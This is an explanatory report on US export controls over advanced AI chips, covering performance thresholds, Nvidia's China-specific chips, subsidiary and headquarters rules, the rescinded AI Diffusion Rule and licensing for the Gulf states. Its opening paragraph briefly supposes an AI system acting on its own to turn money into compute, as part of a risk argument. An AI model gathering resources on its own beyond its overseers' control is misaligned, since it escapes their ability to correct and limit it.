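# US Export Controls on AI Chips, Smuggling and Overseas Renting: How Far They Limit Who Can Buy Computing Power

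## How AI chips are sold and how US export law reaches them

Arguments about the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often treat money, compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) and other resources as interchangeable. They assume that anyone who gains one of these, whether a government, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own, can soon get the rest. If sellers have to turn some buyers away, those buyers either can't turn money into compute or need more time and money to do so than these arguments assume.

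Since October 2022, US export controls (rules on which goods may go abroad, and to whom) have required sellers of advanced AI chips to turn away some buyers based on who they are, where they are and who owns them. The main target is China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance was in the United States and 15% was in China, but many of these machines serve customers over a network, so their location does not determine who uses them.

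### From the designer to the data center

Neither Nvidia, the American company that sells the most AI chips, nor its rival AMD owns a chip factory. Both send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, or company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. It or a specialist packaging firm then cuts the wafers into separate pieces, joins them to fast memory and tests the result. A server builder such as Dell or Supermicro installs the finished chips in servers, often eight to a machine, along with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. It may sell the servers to a cloud company, which puts them in a data center and rents out time on them, or to a distributor, which resells them.

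A chip may pass through four or five companies in several countries before it runs a customer's model, and Nvidia may never deal with that customer. This is a problem for export law, which depends on who the buyer is. Each seller knows its own customer but often has to rely on what that customer says about the next one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, now requires foreign foundries, chip exporters and data centers to check their customers, including who owns them, under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

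An AI chip's owner and its user are often different companies. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, tracks ownership and use separately. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers the compute that leading developers use, whoever owns it.

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them is of little use. The common unit is the H100-equivalent: a quantity of compute expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model from late 2022, that would supply it. For *n* chips of one type,

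H100-equivalents = *n* × (speed of that chip ÷ speed of an H100),

and for a mixed fleet one adds up the types. In the third quarter of 2026, for instance, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs, which Google designs with it. Epoch AI puts these at 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 apiece. The ratio captures raw speed and leaves out memory, networking and software, so two fleets of the same nominal size can differ in what they are able to train.

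The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Running them all would take over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. These figures are estimates because Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue, prices and remarks in earnings reports. The amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, so a shipment that would have been large in 2023 is now modest.

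### Exports, licenses and lists

BIS controls chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover items ranging from machine tools to encryption software. Applying the EAR to a sale means determining first whether the goods are subject to the regulations and, if they are, whether that particular sale needs a license.

The regulations cover three kinds of transaction. An export sends goods out of the United States, a re-export sends them from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who holds them or how they are used within a single foreign country. US law therefore still applies to an AI chip after its first sale. For example, a data center in Singapore may need US government permission to sell its old servers to another company there, because the sale is an in-country transfer. All three terms describe transactions in goods, but a customer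 who logs in to a distant server receives no goods. In November 2026 BIS issued a control specifically for data centers that serve such customers.

An export license is the government's permission for one of these transactions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may review an application case by case or under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 7 rule that began the present controls, put most applications to send AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS expected the new license requirement to bring in about 1,600 more applications a year. The rule left few exceptions to that requirement: repairs and replacement parts for lawfully delivered equipment, software updates for the same equipment, and shipments for US government agencies.

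Several of the controls apply only where the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden destination or use. The regulations define that word to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid these controls by declining to ask. BIS can also write to a company to tell it that certain shipments need a license. In late August 2022, it sent notices to Nvidia and AMD that limited their sales to China some weeks before the general rule came out, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*.

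US export law relies heavily on two lists to sort buyers, one of which is a list of countries. BIS puts countries into lettered and numbered groups, and Country Group D:5 holds those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China here includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules always name it separately. Since 2023 the rules have applied according to where a buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, as well as the buyer's address.

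The other is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may receive controlled goods only under license. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. To add an organization, it needs "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. That standard is well below proof in court, so a listing shows only that US officials reached this view.

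China's National University of Defense Technology shows how listing works and where it falls short. BIS listed it in 2015 for using American processors in two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which US officials believed served nuclear weapons work. Listed organizations could still get parts for their machines from factories outside the United States, so in October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for the university and 27 other Chinese organizations on the list, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

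### The foreign direct product rule

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and a distributor sells in Malaysia may never enter the United States. US law reaches it through the foreign direct product rules, which make foreign-made goods subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) when they are made with specified US technology or software, or with equipment derived from it. Rules of this kind existed before the AI chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gathered them into one section of the EAR in February 2022. That October, it added a rule for advanced computing.

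The conditions of the advanced computing rule are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. Take the chip bound for Malaysia. It has to be of a controlled kind, which depends on its performance (a computer that contains such chips also counts). And it has to descend from American technology, in either of two ways:

- The chip is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is itself subject to US rules. Software for designing chips is an obvious candidate.
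- The chip comes from a factory that is a direct product of listed US technology or software, or from a "major component" of a factory that is.

The second way gives the rule most of its reach. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, whether it was built in the United States or elsewhere. A single essential machine of American design therefore brings a factory's advanced AI chips under US law, even if the factory, its owners and its engineers are all Taiwanese. TSMC's production lines contain many such machines, from suppliers like Applied Materials and Lam Research.

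The chip's destination also matters, and BIS has widened this condition over time. In 2022 it covered chips that the seller knew were headed for China, either on their own or inside another product. In 2023 BIS added more countries, as well as companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever they took delivery. The condition now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in its November 2026 rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The chip in Malaysia is therefore subject to the EAR whoever buys it. Whether the sale needs a license is a separate question, but sales to most buyers in Malaysia have needed one since November 19, 2026.

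When BIS applied a related rule to the 28 listed organizations, it justified this reach by noting that many supercomputer parts depend on US technology but are not made in the United States. A control on goods leaving American ports would have missed them. The rule does not cover chips designed and made without the listed technology, software or equipment, which gives Chinese chipmakers a lasting reason to replace their American tools. It also does not station US officials in foreign warehouses, so foreign companies comply mainly because they have something to lose. For example, a foundry that BIS cut off from American machines and spare parts would struggle to keep making advanced chips.

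### The aims of the 2022 rule, and the rules since

At the start of the October 2022 rule, BIS said it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work and surveillance. BIS wrote that China was using such systems to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming. It said China was also using them to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced weapons, and was using AI to monitor and track its own citizens.

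One reason to restrict sales to all of China, and not just to its army, is "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defense industry, which makes it hard to tell what a given item is for. BIS made this argument about help for Chinese chip factories, but it applies at least as well to the chips, since the same server can train a shopping assistant or simulate a warhead. BIS said it aimed to limit China's AI and supercomputing "for uses that are contrary to" US security and foreign policy interests, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added that it had also tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. Morrison Foerster describes the aim more broadly, as limiting Chinese companies' ability to get the compute for frontier AI models, military and civilian alike. The broader description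 seems closer to how the controls work in practice, because a license requirement for every buyer in China applies to a commercial AI developer as much as to a weapons laboratory.

None of these aims concerns how much compute any one buyer may hold. Under the 2022 rule, a rich company in California or Tokyo could still buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it. The controls prevent only particular buyers from getting more compute by spending more money.

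Companies complained that the 2022 rule took effect with almost no warning. BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. This concern is one reason BIS has issued most of the chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect first and are opened to public comment afterwards.

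The first of the main rules after October 7, 2022 was a revision that BIS issued in October 2023, most of it effective on November 17. BIS published corrections in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) on April 4, 2024, then issued *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) on October 2 and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) on December 5. In the last week of the Biden administration, it published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) a day later. Under the Trump administration, BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*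 (2025). It published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) on January 15, 2026. The latest rule, on remote access, came on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and, following an executive order, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" used in earlier rules with "super intelligence". BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027.

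## Which chips are controlled: the performance thresholds

BIS defines the AI chips it controls by their technical performance. The limits are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, its catalog of controlled goods. An ordinary laptop processor falls far below them and an H100 far above. Since 2022 Nvidia has designed several products for Chinese buyers that perform just below the limits, and BIS has responded by changing what it measures.

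### The 2022 test: speed and links

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added chips to the list only if they met both of these conditions:

- The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding up both directions and all its connections except those to its working memory.

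Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Many AI chips run about twice as fast at half the bit length, so multiplying speed by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800.

Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training large models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s. It exceeded the first threshold by 4% and met the second almost exactly, so BIS probably chose the numbers with the A100 in mind.

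The condition on links between chips kept the control narrow. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers spread it over many, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly during training. *Nvidia shipping replacement GPU to China after US ban* (2022) quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describing an attempt to limit the controls to chips designed for networking together in data centers and supercomputers.

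Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the processing speed of an A100 but slower links that exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. At least two major Chinese server makers were offering it in November 2022, one of them in a product it had earlier advertised with the A100, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit. BIS had also covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a software lock that buyers could remove would not have been enough.

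Nvidia then did the same to the H100. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*, citing Reuters, reported that the resulting H800 had links about half as fast. Nvidia later gave the figures as 400 GB/s for the H800 and 900 GB/s for the H100. Both chips perform the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic used in AI training at the same speed.

### The 2023 test: TPP and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on links and introduced two new measures. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is a tidied version of the old speed calculation:

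TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can in theory perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore normally the speed on the data sheet times the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest TPP. Nvidia advertises speeds up to twice as high for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros, but BIS uses the "dense" figure.

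The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area, in square millimeters, covers every processing die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern chips. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one of four clauses:

| Clause | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
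| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

With a TPP limit alone, Nvidia could have divided a powerful chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, and a buyer could have bought more of them. The density clauses cover small chips that are fast for their size. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said it wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training.

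BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, so most gaming cards are not controlled. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, too high for the exemption, and Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China. BIS also created a license exception, which requires advance notice to BIS, for gaming chips above 4,800 and data-center chips controlled under 3A090.b. The exception did not cover data-center chips controlled under 3A090.a.

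The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, on a die of 814 square millimeters:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19

That is more than three times the TPP threshold in clause a.1, and the density is well over the limit in a.2. The H800 has slower links but the same TPP, because the formula doesn't include link speed. The A800, at 4,992, also meets a.1, so both of Nvidia's redesigned chips came under control.

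Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

TPP = 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

performance density = 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is about half the 4,800 threshold in clause a.1, and its density is about half the 5.92 in a.2. Its density is also below the 3.2 required by b.2. It meets the density requirement in b.1, but that clause doesn't cover it because its TPP is about 30, or a little over 1%, below the required 2,400.

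The area in the calculation is the same as the H100's because Nvidia used the same large die and disabled much of its processing circuitry. The formula counts the whole die, including disabled circuits, so switching circuits off lowers a chip's density along with its TPP. An H20 built on a die only as large as it needed would have had a much higher density, and BIS would have controlled it under clause a.2 or b.2.

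### Why the H20 was still useful for running models

BIS did not include memory in either formula, so Nvidia had no need to cut it. The H20, Nvidia's chip for the restricted market, came with 96 gigabytes of memory that the processor could read at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 80 gigabytes at 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100.

Memory matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Reading all of it once takes an H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 about 21. The arithmetic for one token, at two operations per parameter, takes the H20 about half a millisecond and the H100 less than a tenth of a millisecond. Reading memory therefore takes up nearly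 all of the time on both chips, so the H20 produces each token faster.

A company can serve several customers at once, using each reading of the parameters for all of them. The reading time stays the same, but the arithmetic grows with each customer. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. This simplified calculation leaves out the memory that each conversation needs for its own text. Including it would favor the H20 further when conversations are long. The H20 was a good chip for running models for a modest number of users at a time, but weaker for very large batches.

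In training, however, the H100 is almost seven times as fast. A developer feeds the chip large blocks of text at once, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the parameters.

### Controls on memory and the letter about the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first set a limit on memory in December 2024, but only for memory sold separately. Nearly all advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data quickly. Even a fast processor is of limited use if it has to wait for data. BIS wrote that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, and that it wanted to slow China's efforts to produce such chips at home.

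The control, in a new clause 3A090.c, applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package ÷ its area.

A stack of HBM3, the type of memory in the H100, can deliver about 819 GB/s from just over a square centimeter, or about 7 GB/s per square millimeter. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS limited density rather than total bandwidth because chipmakers could have avoided a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. It made an exception for memory below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter that US and allied companies send to packaging plants they trust, provided the companies track it.

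The memory control did not cover HBM packaged with a processor. BIS reasoned that the existing processor rules were sufficient for the combined product. They were not sufficient for the H20, because its processor was under every limit and the limits did not count memory. A Chinese company could no longer freely import HBM for its own chips, but it could still buy HBM attached to an H20.

BIS closed this gap in April 2025 without changing the formulas. It used its power to write to individual companies, and told Nvidia on April 9 that it needed a license to send the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 formulas used neither measure, though BIS had used link speed before.

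Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of H20s, and it warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It later reported a lower charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter because it had found other uses for some of the materials. AMD, which received a similar requirement for its MI308 chip, expected charges of up to about $800 million. The Trump administration reversed its halt on H20 sales three months later, though Nvidia still needed licenses (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

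### The January 2026 limits

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set a second, higher line. A chip below it still needs a license for China, but BIS reviews the application case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. To qualify, a chip must have both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The manufacturers' published figures give these results:

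| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is the same. BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS set the limit to admit it. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, exceeds both limits, though exceeding either would exclude it.

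Memory bandwidth here means the rate at which the chip can exchange data with all its working memory, inside or outside the package. A designer can exclude memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices from this figure, but must then count that traffic toward the chip's link speed. Applicants must report the link speed, although BIS set no limit on it. An independent US laboratory must then test samples from each shipment to confirm the figures.

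To qualify for the easier review, BIS also requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and applicants have to explain any change in its specifications since launch. This excludes any new chip made only for China, however slow it is. Without this requirement, chipmakers could have redesigned their chips again to meet the performance limits. Half a B200, for example, would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, well within both limits.

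The first H200s reached China in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Morrison Foerster lists no new chip thresholds among the main changes of November 2026. That month, BIS also began to use TPP to measure data centers, with a limit of 12,000,000 TPP on the compute they may provide to Chinese companies without a license.

### What redesign costs the buyer

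Critics of fixed thresholds object that chip designers can learn from a published number exactly how good a product may be. Nvidia's record supports this objection, since the A800 and H800 avoided the link condition and the H20 came within about 1% of a TPP limit. Defenders reply that a chip below the limit is still worse, so the control works even when designers build just under it.

That reply is weak for the A800 and H800. Nvidia did not reduce their processing speed, so a chip working by itself was no slower. The slower links were a handicap in large clusters. techyes (2022) relayed a Wall Street Journal assessment that the A800 would be as good as the A100 for simple tasks but significantly less effective in something like a supercomputer. But engineers could work around much of the handicap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.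 Its technical report describes how it overlapped computing with communication and assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to moving data. Some of this would have been worthwhile on H100s too, so the slower links probably affected DeepSeek's engineering workload more than its computing power.

The defenders have a much better case when the H20 is used for training. Matching the raw processing speed of 10,000 H100s takes about 67,000 H20s. These would draw about 27 megawatts instead of 7 at the chips' rated maximum power, before counting the extra servers, cooling and network equipment. A buyer with enough money could in principle pay for all this, but would get far less training from each chip and each megawatt. The penalty was much smaller for running models, and there was none for small batches, so a threshold holds buyers back only if it limits the part of the chip that their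 work depends on.

Redesigning a chip also gives Nvidia time to sell it before the rules change. Nvidia could sell the A800 without a license for about a year before BIS changed the test, and it sold the H20 for more than a year before the April 2025 letter. Tightening a threshold stops new sales, but buyers keep the chips they already have.

BIS could make redesign harder by relying less on published numbers, as it did with the letter, but this can be expensive for a company that has built its products to the published limits, as Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge shows. Measuring more features of each chip would make the rules more complex. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the chip test in 2023, partly to make the calculations easier, and the simpler test left out links and memory. By December 2024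 BIS was acknowledging that carefully targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones.

Nvidia plans small first shipments of another chip designed for Chinese customers, several of whom have already placed orders, according to two employees cited in Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*.

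## How a buyer's location and ownership decide whether it may buy

Nvidia can sell its best chips to some customers without a license, while some others need a license that BIS will probably refuse. BIS requires a license if the buyer is caught by either of two tests. The destination test depends on the country where the chips will go. The headquarters test depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and it applies wherever outside the United States the buyer takes delivery.

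### The two tests

At first BIS restricted AI chips only by destination. From October 2022 it required a license to send them to China, and from January 2023 to Macau. A Chinese company could therefore set up a subsidiary in Singapore to buy H100s and install them in a data center there. The sale needed no license because the chips never entered China, and the parent's engineers could use them over a network.

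The Bureau of Industry and Security added the headquarters test in its October 2023 rule to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. Since November 17, 2023, a subsidiary in Singapore has counted as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China.

In the same rule, BIS widened the destination test to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan, and D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia. BIS left out the few countries, such as Israel, that also belong to the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6. *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, attributes the wider reach to BIS's concerns about national security and about diversion, in which goods go to a user or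 country other than the one declared.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil were in none of these three groups. A locally owned company in any of these countries could buy as many H100s as it could pay for.

The headquarters test relies on identifying a parent company, so it may miss a firm that Chinese individuals own directly. It also does not cover an independent firm that buys chips to serve Chinese customers. The seller has to identify the ultimate parent, which can be hard when the buyer is a new company with owners in several countries.

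### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork of rules with a single worldwide system. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send the stronger class of AI chips (3A090.a) to any country, but exempted some buyers. Biden officials indicated they had consulted President-elect Trump's team on the rule, according to news reports cited in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

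The rule in effect sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Eighteen allies and partners**, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. An exception let companies based there buy without a license or a cap.
- **Most other countries**, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states. BIS would presume approval until a country had received its allocation of chips, and refuse applications after that.
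- **Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau.** BIS would continue to presume denial, whatever the quantity.

Each allocation gave a country 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. Faster chips used up more of the allocation, so it covered fewer of them. An order for 10,000 of Nvidia's B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, would have taken 360 million TPP, nearly half of a country's allocation. For the first time, BIS was limiting how much compute buyers in friendly countries could have, as well as which buyers could have it.

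There were several ways around the allocation, which the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized. One exception covered small orders, and the White House put its limit at about 1,700 advanced chips. Another covered chips sent abroad for development, production or storage, since much of the supply chain is in Asia. Large data center companies could also apply to become "validated end users", which would free them from applying for each shipment:

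- *Universal* status was for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and it let them build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. A US company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home, and it could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.
- *National* status was for companies from anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries, and it covered specified locations. The White House said a company could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips this way over two years.

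BIS also controlled the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced AI models, starting with those trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. The European Commission objected because only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies, although goods and services move freely between all 27. Commission officials said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk.

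Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. But BIS did not remove the rule from the regulations for another 18 months.

### A year of doubt about subsidiaries

The way BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule put the headquarters test in doubt. The test originally had its own paragraph in the regulations, covering both the stronger chips in 3A090.a and the weaker ones in 3A090.b. In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement for the stronger chips into the new worldwide license requirement. Chinese subsidiaries no longer needed a separate rule, because every buyer abroad would need a license. Four months later, BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements.

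An exporter could read this in two ways. BIS might have dropped only what was new, in which case a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary still needed a license. Or it might have dropped the whole worldwide requirement, which was by then the only provision requiring the subsidiary to get a license for the strongest chips. Under the second reading, oddly, the subsidiary would have needed a license for a weak chip but not for a B200.

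On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered companies' recent questions about whether the 2023 requirement still applied to the strongest chips. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. BIS reasoned that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had never covered this requirement, because the requirement was older than the rule. BIS added that genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice".

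Accounts differ on whether there had been a gap in the meantime. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department itself created the gap with its May 2025 announcement, and it was unclear how many chips had gone through it. Trump administration officials denied that there had been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The law firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) took a middle view, describing the guidance as a response to industry confusion.

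BIS's reading is coherent, but BIS took more than a year to publish it. Until then, a seller could reasonably argue that it didn't need a license, though a cautious one would have applied anyway. The allowance for chips already in data centers suggests BIS thought some sellers might have shipped without a license. Without a count of these sales, though, the gap can't be treated as a large source of Chinese compute.

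### Five more countries in November 2026

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and restored the earlier requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It then extended that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these five countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Lutnick can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also addresses data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

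The license requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. The seller must report these shipments, monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption is the first use of the headquarters test in a buyer's favor. If Amazon and a Malaysian company built data centers on neighboring plots in Johor, Malaysia, only the Malaysian company would need a license for its chips. A Japanese or German company building there would need one too, although its government is a US ally.

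BIS also allowed 30 days for certain shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, with writing the rule, which BIS would usually do itself.

### One order from five buyers

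Suppose five companies each order 10,000 of Nvidia's best data center chips. These are A100s in mid-2022, H100s or H200s in 2024, and chips at least as powerful as the B200 in 2026. None of the buyers is on the Entity List or works for a military, and none plans to resell the chips or rent them to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Mid-2022 | 2024 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas firm, for use in Texas | No license | No license | No license | No license |
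| US firm building in Malaysia | No license | No license | License required on paper, but not enforced | No license, but the seller must report |
| Malaysian firm, for use in Malaysia | No license | No license | License required on paper, but not enforced | License required |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm, for use in Singapore | No license | License required | License required | License required |
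| Beijing firm, for use in Beijing | No license | License required, presumption of denial | License required, presumption of denial | License required, presumption of denial |

In mid-2022, all five could buy on the same terms, so the order depended only on price and how many chips Nvidia could supply. That ended for the Beijing firm in late August 2022, when BIS wrote to Nvidia. The Singapore subsidiary could keep buying until November 2023, which gave its parent more than a year to get chips it couldn't import. It may have had a second chance between May 2025 and May 2026, if its supplier believed BIS was no longer enforcing the requirement.

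If the Beijing firm ordered H200s instead in June or December 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security would review the license application case by case.

The Texas firm needs no license because nothing leaves the country. Under the two tests, a Chinese company's American subsidiary can also buy chips for a data center in Texas without an export license, because the headquarters test covers only destinations outside the United States. The subsidiary would need a license to send the chips to its parent.

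The Malaysian firm's position changed the most in 2026. BIS may approve its order, but unlike an American competitor in the same town, the firm has to apply for a license and wait. In the meantime, it can't promise its customers or lenders that the chips will arrive.

### How the UAE and Saudi Arabia obtained chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have very large state investment funds and want to become centers of AI computing, but money was not enough to get them the chips. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that it needed licenses to sell A100s and H100s to some customers in the Middle East. The October 2023 rule then brought both countries under the destination test because they were in Country Group D:4.

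American companies building in the region needed licenses too. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it accumulate computing power equal to 21,500 A100s in the UAE. In September 2025 it obtained licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400. By raw speed, the two amounts equal about 26,000 H100s, a modest total for one of the world's largest chip buyers. Microsoft said it had done substantial work to meet the licenses' cybersecurity and other conditions. Its local partner, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, had been phasing out Chinese hardware since 2023 to keep working with American suppliers.

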